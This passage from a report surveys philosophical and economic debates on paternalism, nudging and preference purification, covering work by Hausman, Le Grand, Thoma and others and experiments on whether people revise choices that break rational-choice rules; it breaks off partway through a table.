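Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, calls such rules a "folk theory" of well-being, which holds that pain is generally bad, that good friends are ordinarily good, and that health ordinarily matters more than sweets. He thinks it "hopeless" to base public policy on true preferences, because an official could never discover them, even if a close friend could with psychiatric help. The official knows the folk theory, but it is too coarse to show what is best for a particular person. Mortimer, another of Hausman's examples, has just lost his job and may need chocolate cake more than fruit today.

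A coarse theory can support a nudge without supporting a ban. Suppose a hundred customers usually take cake. Sixty would each gain 3 units of well-being by switching to fruit, and forty, like Mortimer, would each lose 5. Banning cake would do more harm than good, with gains of 180 and losses of 200. Moving the cake to the back might shift only thirty people. If twenty-eight of them gain 3 and two lose 5, the net gain is 74. This result depends on the people who switch being mostly the ones who benefit. That may not be true of cigarettes, because the people smoking harms most may be too addicted to respond. Hausman admits that gentle methods can miss the people who most need help. He is more willing to accept coercion for seat belts, because going without one isn't addictive and enforcement is cheap and unintrusive.

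Scoccia (2019), in *Paternalisms and Nudges*, asks whether Thaler and Sunstein can defend nudges against smoking and overeating as means paternalism. Their libertarian critics say that these habits are often perfectly rational, so the nudges impose ends that people reject. Scoccia thinks it is hard to say whether the habits are rational, but he agrees with the critics that Thaler and Sunstein don't take people's true preferences seriously enough. He finds this especially clear in Sunstein's reply to the objection that nudging violates autonomy.

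If so, the nudges can't be justified as deferring to people's own ends. A defender of nudging could argue instead from what is good for the person nudged. She could then admit that some smokers rank pleasure above a longer life, but she would have to argue that quitting would be better for them anyway, which is harder to tell a smoker directly.

### Goods that are useful for almost any ends

Generic means paternalism is meant to stay closer to people's own ends without relying on claims about how they rank them. It allows for the possibility that they have no such ranking. Ruth values both health and pleasure, but she has never had to choose between them in general, only whether to smoke the next cigarette. If someone asked how many months of life she would give up for a lifetime of after-dinner cigarettes, she might have no answer, not even one she is unaware of.

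A person will probably find it easier to get whatever she ends up wanting if she is alive, healthy and solvent. Generic means paternalism therefore promotes what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, such as liberty and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Its defenders add health to the list.

The case for intervening is that choices add up over a lifetime, as Ruth's cigarettes do, but nobody chooses the total. The harm also falls on an older person who can't go back and object. Welfare states already respond to this by making people pay for pensions during their working lives, so this kind of paternalism extends a familiar practice.

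This is a good argument for pension defaults and for banning trans fats, where people give up little that they care about. It is weaker where people would lose something they enjoy, because pleasure isn't on the usual lists of primary goods. An official considering a tax on snacks would weigh better health against reduced liberty, and the taste of the snacks would not count directly. Pleasure is almost the only reason for Ruth to smoke her one cigarette after dinner. Her liberty to enjoy it does count, but to know how much, the official would have to find out how much the cigarette matters to her, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

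It also treats every stage of life as equally important. Someone who would trade a comfortable old age for an extraordinary youth may disagree, and calling health a means doesn't answer her objection.

### Le Grand's two defences

Le Grand also wants to avoid picking out a true self. His utilitarian defence compares the benefit an eighteen-year-old, whom he calls Jane, gets from smoking with the harm it is likely to do her decades later. The older Jane's interests don't automatically take priority. Le Grand mentions, for example, that a government might limit working hours to protect workaholics' present health and families, despite some setback to their future careers.

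In his contractarian defence, the government bargains with young Jane on behalf of her older self, as if they were two people. He then asks whether a contractarian needs the second self, and adapts an example from Sugden. Jane inherits a crate of vintage wine from her uncle, but would rather have had his computer. A paternalistic father might stop her from selling the wine because she will appreciate it later. A contractarian father buys it from her cheaply, stores it, and sells it back at a higher price once her tastes have changed. Jane agrees to both sales, so he never overrules her.

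Jane can't sell her health and buy it back. The government can only imitate the trade by paying her not to smoke now and taxing her later. Le Grand thinks this is still paternalism if the younger and older Jane are the same person, since the government is replacing her judgement with its own for her future good. The policy avoids being paternalistic only if the older Jane counts as a separate person whom the younger one is harming.

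The two defences can support different policies. Suppose young Jane would give up smoking for £20,000. If quitting is worth £50,000 to her older self, the government can arrange a bargain that suits both. If it is worth only £10,000, no bargain is possible and Jane goes on smoking. The utilitarian defence doesn't need a bargain, so it could support taxing her cigarettes without compensation if smoking did her more harm than good over her whole life.

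The contract is gentler on young Jane, but it makes her older self pay her to stop doing harm, whereas people usually expect a polluter to pay for the damage. The older Jane also hasn't agreed to the tax that will finance the deal. The government assumes that she would, so the contract depends on hypothetical consent, which Enoch argued can't replace a person's own decision. The utilitarian defence is simpler. Le Grand supports it by saying that most people want to maximise their lifetime utility, but someone willing to argue directly from Jane's good wouldn't need that claim.

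### Whether the argument imposes values

A government that justifies its policies by appealing to people's well-being has to say what is good for them. Hausman recognises that this is a special difficulty for liberals, who expect governments to stay neutral between reasonable views of a good life. He answers that nearly everyone accepts that health is good, and that a nudge leaves those who weigh it differently free to do as they please.

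Hausman adds that defenders of nudging already make such judgements. Thaler and Sunstein say that they don't want to tell people how to live, yet in *Nudge* they deny that people's current eating, smoking and drinking can reasonably be called the best way to promote their well-being. Hausman thinks they should admit that they rely on premises about what makes people better off.

Openness has a practical advantage. If an official tells Ruth that smoking shortens lives and that a shorter life would be worse for her, she can dispute both claims. If he tells her instead that deep down she wants to quit, he can treat her denial as another sign of her addiction. But openness doesn't give him the authority to overrule her, just as a government doesn't gain the authority to impose a state religion by being frank about it.

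Sunstein has since moved somewhat closer to Hausman's view. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), he proposes that outsiders should presume a person is the best judge of her own well-being if she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. Evidence about her welfare can rebut this presumption even then, because the ends she chooses may make her life go worse.

The economist Douglas Bernheim disagrees. He accepts that people make mistakes about means, as when someone who wants an apple picks the box with a pear in it. But if an analyst objects to what a person ultimately wants, Bernheim considers that only a difference of opinion about what makes a life good.

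Sunstein replies that an analyst may have data showing, for example, that people who move to California expecting to be happier there are wrong. That is fair, but the mistake is a failed prediction, and anyone who gives authority to informed preferences can accept the point. He also replies that some choices are mistakes on any reasonable view of a good life. That would justify overruling a person's ends, but few choices are so clearly bad. Sunstein himself urges caution and warns against equating welfare with pleasant feelings. He imagines a professional tennis player who gets little fun from the game but wants to see how good she can become. Officials who measured only her enjoyment would try to talk her out of playing.

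### What a person's own evaluation adds

If Ruth's preferences are only evidence of what is good for her, better evidence could replace them. A doctor who could predict her well-being more accurately than she can would have no further reason to ask what she wants. Many people would object that her view of her life counts because the life is hers, however well someone else can predict it. Bernheim makes this objection too, and Sunstein observes that it appeals to autonomy rather than welfare.

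Someone who argues from well-being can accept autonomy as a separate limit. Ruth's good would then be the reason to help her, and her right to the final say would restrict how others may do it. Hausman comes close to this when he compares two employers. One teaches her staff to compare pension plans and then requires them to choose. The other sets a default so that her staff will save what she considers prudent. Both leave every option open, but the second is trying to control what her employees choose.

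Hausman takes this worry seriously, but suspects that nudges are too weak to do much damage. He cites a 2017 trial in which electronic reminders, payments and social support did not get patients to take their medicine more reliably after a heart attack. As he says, one study proves little. The result is also awkward for defenders of nudging, because nudges too weak to threaten people's autonomy may also be too weak to help them.

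### The vegetarian's lunch

A limit on interference doesn't fully answer the objection, because a person's preferences can matter even when nobody restricts her. Suppose Grill's vegetarian has become anaemic. Iron tablets make her sick, and her doctor says she would feel better if she ate some beef. She avoids meat for the sake of animals and doesn't think avoiding it does her any good. She has told the canteen manager all this, and that she is sometimes tempted. He has one beef wrap and one hummus wrap, and she will probably take whichever he puts in front.

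If he goes by her preferences, he should put the hummus in front. She knows the facts, is deeply committed, and would rather resist the temptation. Conly's kind of means paternalism would support the same choice, since it takes her ends as given. But if he goes by her well-being, he seems to have a reason to put the beef in front. Her preference for hummus isn't evidence of what is good for her, because she isn't aiming at her own good. Hausman doesn't discuss such a case, but he says that in a world much more pleasant than ours, paternalistic policy might try to limit altruism.

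The manager could reply that living by her principles is also good for her. If her anaemia is mild, this may be enough for both approaches to favour the hummus. But as it gets worse, the harm to her health will eventually outweigh the good of keeping her principles. An argument from well-being will then favour the beef, even if she would still accept the illness for the animals' sake.

Many people would still put the hummus in front well past that point, and would think that a manager who steered her towards beef for her own good had let her down. If they are right, her preference matters in a way that her well-being doesn't explain. The same manager could more easily justify putting fruit in front of Mary, because she wants both the mousse and her health for her own sake, and he has good reason to think the mousse will do her more harm than good.

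Ruth's one cigarette after dinner is harder to classify, because she too is thinking of her own good. Her preferences would give officials no reason to interfere, but an appeal to her well-being could still support a tax or a ban if they judged that the cigarette did her more harm than good. They would have to know better than Ruth how much that pleasure is worth in her life, and Hausman's folk theory is too coarse for them to work that out.

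## Whether true preferences can be recovered from inconsistent choices

If general rules about well-being can't tell officials what Ruth's cigarette after dinner is worth, they might go back to asking what she prefers. But people's choices often imply contradictory preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler offered students coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could end up with a mug or the same sums, yet the median student valued the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling.

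In another experiment, Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to pick a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, regardless of what time of day the snack would arrive.

It seems irrational to let such things affect the choice, but that doesn't settle whether the mug is worth $3.12 or $7.12 to a student. Each student may have a true valuation that is hard to discover, or she may have none, in which case no evidence can help an official who wants to act on it.

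### Removing the errors

Preference purification is the attempt to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had made no errors of reasoning. The name comes from Hausman, who in 2012 recommended the method for measuring welfare but later called it hopeless to base public policy on true preferences.

Recovering true preferences is sometimes easy. Energy companies sell the same electricity on different tariffs, and customers who misread a complicated tariff often pay more than they need to. We can safely assume that they would rather pay less.

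Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, guided only by the patient's earlier answers to questions about hypothetical risks. The answers don't fit expected utility theory, under which people should weight the value of each outcome by its probability. The economists therefore estimate how far the patient exaggerates losses and distorts probabilities, and then remove both effects.

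Suppose a treatment is equally likely to add six months to a patient's life or to take four away. If he gives losses twice the weight of gains, the treatment's expected value is (0.5 × 6) − (2 × 0.5 × 4) = −1, and he would refuse it. A doctor who removes the extra weight gets 3 − 2 = 1 and goes ahead. This corrects the patient's choice only if his aversion to losses is a bias. If he really does care more about losing months than about gaining them, the doctor has overruled his true preference.

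Thaler and Sunstein also rely on purified preferences, though they have denied that such preferences exist. In a 2003 article, they argue that if a cafeteria's layout affects what customers choose, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist", so the director may as well promote their welfare. But in the same article they also judge decisions by what people would choose without errors, the standard they later used in *Nudge*. That standard can guide the director only if an error-free customer would choose the same food wherever it was placed. Infante and colleagues point out that Thaler and Sunstein assume this without defending it.

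### The rational agent inside

According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell distorts the agent's consistent preferences through inattention, miscalculation and weak self-control. Although nobody believes this literally, purification works only if people have some capacity for error-free reasoning that would give them consistent preferences, and its defenders haven't described that reasoning.

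Psychology gives little support to the idea that consistent true preferences lie beneath inconsistent choices. Suppose a customer takes the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is there. Attention explains both choices equally well, and calling one correct and the other distorted adds nothing to the explanation. Kahneman's division of the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2 doesn't support the idea either. System 2 evolved later and may mostly assist System 1, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

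The second part of the critique is that even flawless reasoning may not determine which option a person should choose. In the example, Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. SuperReasoner is an imaginary being with Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. He still has to decide how much health to give up for how much enjoyment, and Joe's values may not settle that. If they don't, SuperReasoner makes no mistake by taking whichever is at the front.

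If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gaps in his ranking arbitrarily, perhaps by tossing a coin and sticking to the result. Joe hasn't done this, and the cafeteria director can't find out how the gaps would have been filled if he had.

This argument about rationality is better than the psychological one, because a standard can be correct even if it plays no part in explaining what people do. Psychologists can explain how a child gets a sum wrong without mentioning the right answer. But the right answer to a sum doesn't depend on the child, whereas Joe's preference has to come from Joe, so he can't get it wrong if his values leave the matter open.

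### Hausman's reply and a later defence

Hausman replied that purification doesn't require assuming an inner agent who has already weighed everything up. He described a Joe who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts are enough to conclude that Joe cares more about health and appearance than about sweets, and that he would prefer the fruit if he were rational.

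Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer by adding to the story in *‘On the Econ within’*. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too slavish about their resolutions. When he isn't hungry and is looking at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria to buy cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which of these is his real self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on whether he is in the cafeteria or in front of the mirror.

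Each side is right about the version of Joe it has in mind. Hausman's inference is reasonable if Joe regrets the cake even while he is eating it and never regrets the fruit, but it fails if he sometimes regrets choosing the fruit too. To find out which is true, researchers have to ask him in more than one state, or let him revise his choices and see what he does.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, cites a later defence that defines purified preferences by their coherence rather than by the reasoning that produced them. It takes all of a person's attitudes, including her beliefs and intentions, and changes as little as possible to make them coherent. Her purified preferences are the preferences in the resulting set. Grill's rule of minimal loss is similar but only removes preferences, whereas this method can also add or replace attitudes. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes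 that this requires choosing the fruit, and intends to take the cake. Replacing his intention to take the cake with one to take the fruit makes his attitudes coherent, without assuming that he has an inner agent.

However, Joe could also become coherent with a single change by dropping his intention to stay healthy. The defence breaks such ties using common knowledge about what is good for people, including that health usually is. This is consistent with treating preferences only as evidence of well-being, since other evidence can be added. But this evidence doesn't come from Joe's preferences. Thoma allows that there may be good reasons to favour health, but says that anyone who does so is no longer simply deferring to what people want. The director could defend promoting the fruit on the ground that health is usually good for people, but not by claiming that Joe preferred the fruit all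 along.

### Ranking only what a person never reverses

Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel developed a method that doesn't depend on hidden preferences. They describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of objects on offer and *d* is the set of conditions that the analyst considers irrelevant, such as the time of day or the display. *C*(*X*, *d*) contains the objects the person is willing to choose in that situation. The rule is then:

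*x* ranks above *y* if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any situation (*X*, *d*) in which *X* contains both *x* and *y*.

One method ranks *x* above *y* if a person never chooses *y* when she could have *x*. Suppose a student would take a mug rather than $3 but not rather than $4, and once she owned the mug, she would sell it for $7 but not for $6. Whether or not she owns the mug, she would choose it over $2 and choose $8 over it, so the method ranks the mug above $2 and below $8. But it doesn't rank the mug against $5, because she would take the $5 if she didn't own the mug and keep the mug if she did.

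Bernheim and Rangel tell the planner to accept such gaps, but they also let him narrow the gaps by excluding suspect choices, which a person makes in conditions that impair her ability to attend to information, process it or do what she wants. Some exclusions are necessary, because without them Conly's man with the antifreeze would count as unambiguously preferring antifreeze to water if he made the same mistake every time.

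But excluding choices makes the result depend on the analyst's judgement again. Suppose a worker picks an apple after lunch and a Mars bar in the late afternoon. If both choices count, the method doesn't rank the two snacks. An analyst who thinks hunger clouds people's judgement will exclude the afternoon choice, which ranks the apple above the Mars bar. One who thinks people forget what hunger is like when they have just eaten will exclude the choice after lunch, and the Mars bar will rank higher.

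Excluding some of a person's choices between *x* and *y* can create a ranking of the two but never remove one, as long as at least one such choice remains. An analyst who wants a definite answer therefore has a motive to judge more choices suspect.

In 2016 Bernheim defended the framework with a narrower test, which Thoma sets out. A choice counts as a mistake only if it rests on a description of the options that conflicts with information available to the chooser, and if she would otherwise have chosen differently. Thoma's example is a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over mince pies for worse snacks because she doesn't know that these sweet British pies contain no meat. An analyst who ignores those choices corrects her belief about the pies without changing her tastes. In Bernheim's terms, the analyst may correct her indirect judgements, which are about means, but not her direct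 judgements, which are about ends.

This test is much harder to abuse than the original one. It doesn't exclude either of the student's valuations of the mug, because she isn't wrong about what she would get. With the snacks, the result at least depends on the right thing, which is whether the worker has wrongly predicted how hungry she will be. If the snack is due late in the afternoon, the worker who chooses when hungry may well predict better. Applying the test still requires some judgement about what information was available to someone like Ruth, who has seen the warnings on cigarette packets but never taken them in.

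### What a default can reveal

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) object that Bernheim and Rangel's method requires observing the same person's choices under several frames, which researchers can seldom do. They add that the method reveals nothing about the preferences of people who choose inconsistently, although these are the people whom the frame affects. Their own approach compares groups rather than tracking one person across frames.

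Suppose a firm offers two pension plans, A and B. It makes A the default for some new employees and B the default for the others. When A is the default, 60% end up with A. When B is the default, only 30% do. Goldin and Reck's approach makes four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change which plan an employee prefers.
- The firm assigns defaults at random, or at least in a way unrelated to how employees would choose.
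- Employees who would choose the same plan under either default prefer that plan.
- A default only attracts, so nobody chooses a plan because it isn't the default.

On these assumptions, the 30% who took A when B was the default would take A either way, and the 40% who took B when A was the default would take B either way. The remaining 30% follow the default. Among the 70% who choose consistently, about 43% (30/70) prefer A.

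The followers' choices give no direct evidence of what they prefer. The share of the workforce that prefers A could therefore be anywhere from 30%, if all the followers prefer B, to 60%, if they all prefer A. A more precise estimate requires knowing how a person's preference is related to her tendency to follow defaults. If the two are unrelated, 43% of the followers prefer A, the same share as among the other workers. But Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail in many cases. For example, people with more to lose from the wrong plan are more likely to take the trouble to opt out, and those who prefer A may have more to lose than those who prefer B.

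Information about the employees can help. Suppose that half of them are under thirty and that the two age groups behave differently:

| Employees | Take A when A is the default | Take A when B is the default | Follow the default | Share of consistent choosers who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under thirty | 80% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Thirty or over | 40% | 30% | 10% | 33% |
| All | 60% | 30% | 30% | 43% |

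Five-sixths of the followers are under thirty. If the followers in each age group have the same preferences as the consistent choosers of that age, about 56% of followers prefer A. This could change which default the firm should use, because the default decides the outcome only for followers. Most consistent choosers prefer B, but they will get it whatever the firm does.

Goldin and Reck also suggest varying how easily the default sways people, for instance by making some memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. The task shouldn't affect which plan they prefer, so comparing the two groups reveals the preferences of people who choose consistently only when they aren't distracted. The researcher still has to extrapolate to everyone else.

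Goldin and Reck applied their approach to data from a company pension plan and found that a sizable majority of consistent employees preferred to enrol. They concluded that, on plausible assumptions, most employees overall preferred to enrol too. But employees who were likely to leave the firm within two years disproportionately preferred not to.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If some employees reject whichever plan is the default, the 30% who took A against the default might all be among them, and the share of the workforce that prefers A could be anything from 0% to 90%. The third assumption fails if people have a bias unrelated to the default. For example, an employee who is too impatient to save may refuse to enrol under every default and be wrong each time.

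Goldin and Reck also assume that every follower prefers one plan to the other. Their method estimates these preferences but can't show that they exist. They accept that anyone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no welfare-relevant preferences should use only the 43% figure for consistent choosers. If the followers are like Sunstein's Mary, who is content with whichever health plan is the default, the 56% figure gives no information about them.

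### Four axioms that can't all hold

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev present an "impossibility result" about inferring true preferences from inconsistent choices in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2022), and state it more formally in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (2023). They define a context as any feature that influences a person's choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to how good the options are for her. The analyst may be wrong. For example, if Joe thinks the cake at the front is fresher, its position gives him a reason to choose it.

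Their four axioms concern a person's choices and her normative preferences, which are the preferences that determine her welfare:

1. *Normative individualism.* One option can be better for her than another only if she chooses it over the other in at least one context. If she chooses it in every context, it is better.
2. *Choice context-independence.* Her choices are the same in every context.
3. *Normative context-independence.* Her normative preferences are the same in every context.
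4. *Consumer sovereignty.* In each context, her normative preferences match her choices.

Traditional welfare economics accepts all four. If the first two are true, the others follow, because she chooses the same option in every context, and that option is therefore better for her in every context.

The framing experiments refute the second axiom, and the third and fourth then conflict. Joe chooses cake in one layout and fruit in the other. Consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for him in the first layout and fruit in the second, but normative context-independence requires the same food to be better for him in both. Normative individualism doesn't settle which food that is, because he doesn't choose either one consistently.

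Lecouteux and Mitrouchev use the axioms to classify five approaches, including two this report has not yet discussed. Harrison and Ross measure people's attitudes to risk in the laboratory, where they expect fewer distractions, and use the results to judge choices such as buying insurance. Kahneman measures welfare by how good or bad people's experiences feel.

| Approach | Axioms it gives up | How it judges what is better for a person |
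|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | None, but only after excluding some choices | By the choices she never reverses |
| Thaler and Sunstein | 2 and 4 | By what she would choose without errors |
| Harrison and Ross | 2 and 4 | By the preferences she shows in the laboratory |
| Sugden | 2 and 3 | By her choice in each context, so he promotes opportunity instead of a fixed ranking |
| Kahneman | 1, 2 and 4 | By how good her experiences feel |

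"Impossibility result" is a strong name for this contradiction, which proves that no method can both defer to every choice and produce a stable ranking when choices vary. People could still have stable preferences, and Thaler and Sunstein never promised to defer to every choice. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev conclude only that there might be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent choices, much as computer scientists have found for machines that learn preferences from behaviour. But anyone who wants a stable ranking has to say which contexts count and why.

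Counting contexts as votes won't solve this problem. Suppose that Joe ranks an apple above cake and cake above yoghurt in the morning. At midday he ranks cake first, then yoghurt, then the apple, and in the evening yoghurt first, then the apple, then cake. The apple beats cake, cake beats yoghurt, and yoghurt beats the apple, each by two contexts to one, so every option loses to another. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev compare this kind of problem to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single voter always decides the result. By analogy, Thaler and Sunstein break this condition by letting an imaginary context without errors decide everything.

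### Thoma's alternative

Thoma wants economists to defer to people's own view of their interests, and she thinks purified preferences create a dilemma for them. If purified preferences are real mental states, then everyone whose choices depend on how the options are framed must sometimes be acting against her own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If they are only what a person would prefer in other circumstances, they may have no connection with what she wants now. Someone who already knew everything might have no desire to read, but we can't infer from this that an ignorant person doesn't want to.

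Thoma's solution is to start from desires about the attributes of options, such as wanting food to be healthy, cheap and tasty. When people have to choose, they combine these desires into a preference, which can be mistaken by their own standards. The vegetarian makes such a mistake when she passes over the mince pie. On this view, analysts should defer to a person's choice unless they have clear evidence of such a mistake. If her choices vary and they lack that evidence, they should treat each choice as an acceptable way of combining her desires and leave the options unranked.

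This amounts to using Bernheim and Rangel's method with Bernheim's later test for mistakes. It also answers the question, raised by Sugden's criticism, of why a measure of welfare should ignore context when choices depend on it. If a customer never picks liquorice over any other snack, wherever it is displayed, the other snacks seem to serve her desires better, however she combines those desires. If she alternates between chocolate and bananas, her desires may not settle which is better. Neither conclusion requires assuming that she has an inner agent.

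The 2026 paper explains why more evidence might not supply the missing rankings. Suppose someone is choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one near the countryside. She picks the small flat after an annoying journey to work, but the large one when she is in an estate agent's office with pictures of nature on the walls. She wants space, nature and a short commute, but her desires don't determine how much of one is worth how much of another.

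Rationality may still require her to settle on one flat, if only because an estate agent could otherwise charge her a fee each time she changed her mind. But that requirement doesn't determine which flat she should choose. Thoma's "precision fallacy" is the inference that if people ought to have precise preferences, economists can measure their welfare precisely.

Thoma makes the same point about risk, using a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have €250 million for certain than a gamble that pays €1.25 billion with probability 0.1, €250 million with probability 0.89, and otherwise nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of €1.25 billion to an 11% chance of €250 million. Let €0 be worth 0 to them, €250 million be worth 1 and €1.25 billion be worth *v*. By expected utility theory, the first preference requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1*v*, so *v* must be below 1.1. The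 second requires 0.1*v* > 0.11, so *v* must be above 1.1. A person could become consistent by changing the first preference, which would make her less cautious, or the second, which would make her more cautious. Thoma suspects that often nothing in the person's psychology determines which change would be truer to her.

When an analyst gives a precise answer anyway, Thoma thinks it tends to come from his own values. Advocates of nudging favour the healthier snack, and formal methods like the one for the unconscious patient favour neutrality about risk. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, similarly argue that if preferences are incomplete, nobody can produce a complete ranking of people's well-being without making a normative choice. Thoma allows such choices, but she wants officials to make them openly and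 under democratic control, instead of presenting them as what people wanted all along.

Her approach may be too cautious about weakness of will. Suppose Ruth knows the risk of smoking and resolves not to smoke, but keeps her resolution only on some evenings. Even as she lights up, she judges that she would do better not to. Because she isn't wrong about the cigarette, Bernheim's test keeps her choices on both kinds of evening in the data, and the method doesn't rank smoking against abstaining. But her judgement is the same every evening, so someone could learn what she prefers by asking her, though not from her choices alone.

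Thoma herself raises a different doubt, that economists are still being paternalistic even if they correct only clear mistakes about means. If liberals defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, she asks, why shouldn't they also defer to people who are wrong about how to get what they want? The vegetarian's case suggests that the answer depends on what the correction involves. The cafeteria can label the mince pies as meat-free and let her decide whether to have one.

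## What people endorse when they review or bind their own choices

A vegetarian who thinks mince pies contain meat can correct her mistake by reading "meat-free" on the box. Researchers can test subtler inconsistencies similarly, by showing people what they chose and asking whether they want to change it. Someone who helps people avoid a choice in future can say he is following their judgement if they rejected that choice on review, but not if they stood by it, even if it breaks a principle of rationality.

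### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people would bind their own choices to rules. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six standard rules of rational choice. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. For each rule, participants could have a choice made for them according to the rule or make it themselves, and this decision could affect their earnings. They opted for the rule about 85% of the time.

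Participants then chose among gambles with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked gambles that often lead people to break the rules, and wanting to follow a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. People who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't selected it, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the last stage, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave the conflict unresolved. In 47% of the 468 conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the rule. They gave up the rule in 13% and left 37% unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret changing a choice to fit the rule as a sign that the person regards the original choice as a mistake.

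To check whether participants were only doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Participants selected these opposite rules only about 10% of the time. Those who selected one and then broke it saw the same kind of neutrally worded screen. If participants revised only to please the experimenters, they should have revised as readily for an opposite rule as for an original one.

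The table gives the share of conflicts in which people changed their choices to fit the rule or its opposite, with the number of conflicts in brackets.

| Rule | Changed to fit the rule | Changed to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option she didn't choose doesn't change her choice | 78% (63) | 14% (42) |
| Transitivity | 66% (41) | 0% (22) |
| Consistency: she makes the same choice each time | 79% (52) | 43% (7) |
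| Branch independence: a part that two gambles share doesn't affect her choice, whatever it is | 55% (22) | 25% (8) |
| Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which she prefers | 34% (96) | 24% (29) |
| Dominance: she takes the gamble with better odds at every level of prize | 29% (194) | 44% (16) |
| All | 47% (468) | 20% (124) |

People who select silly rules may be unusual, so a fairer comparison includes only those who selected both a rule and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 40% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 19%. So nearly half of their revisions towards sensible rules might be mere obedience, but the rest look genuine.

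Obedience might fully explain why participants changed their choices to fit independence, the rule that people break in Allais's puzzle when they insist on €250 million for certain. When Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated this part online with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31%. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up independence (36% against 17%), while above-average scorers did each about equally often. If reflection led people to accept the rule, we would expect the reverse. So an analyst who wants to correct people's caution in Allais's puzzle can't cite this experiment as evidence that they would agree with him.

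Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule, allowing for each person having given several answers. They found a reliable difference between a rule and its opposite only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The lack of a reliable difference for consistency means little, because so few people had selected its opposite.

A later online experiment on irrelevant alternatives had 451 participants in the United States. Those who had selected the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory experiment, the figures were 71% and 17%, so the effect was still present online but much smaller. Half of the online participants had also selected the opposite rule, which raises doubts about how many understood what they were endorsing.

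Bayle and colleagues suggest that people fail to correct violations of the harder rules because they can't see how those rules apply. They also say that people who break the independence rule are better understood as rejecting it, citing a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people kept violating the rule after reading arguments for it. These explanations conflict, because someone who doesn't see that her choices break a rule hasn't rejected it. A clearer explanation might still change her mind.

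In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. They presented the same choice in different forms, such as a gamble shown once in two steps and once in a single step. If a student's answers differed, the researchers put both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students could change one answer, switch both or keep both.

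Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the procedure. By the end, they gave inconsistent answers in 8.4% of the cases where they could have, down from 22.4% at the start. Violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. When students were invited to change answers that were already consistent, they did so 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% when their answers conflicted.

The 1.9% figure rules out the possibility that students changed answers merely because someone asked. It doesn't rule out pressure to be consistent, because a student whose two answers already match feels no such pressure. Better evidence comes from the one principle students kept breaking, which is roughly that a choice shouldn't depend on what might have happened but didn't. Students reviewed these conflicts in the same way as the others, yet they broke the principle no less often by the end. If they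 had simply been giving in to the researchers, they should have started following this principle too.

The students didn't become systematically more or less cautious as they became more consistent, although the estimates are imprecise. This fits Thoma's view that a demand for consistency doesn't settle how much risk someone should take.

### When people stand by their choices

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the standard rules too attractive by setting them beside silly ones, and had given participants no reason to break them. They therefore left out the opposite rules and called the others "choice assistants". Everyone could review all the choices relevant to a rule together, whether or not they had broken it. Some of the 237 participants in the main analysis, at the University of Bonn,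 saw gambles set out like this:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

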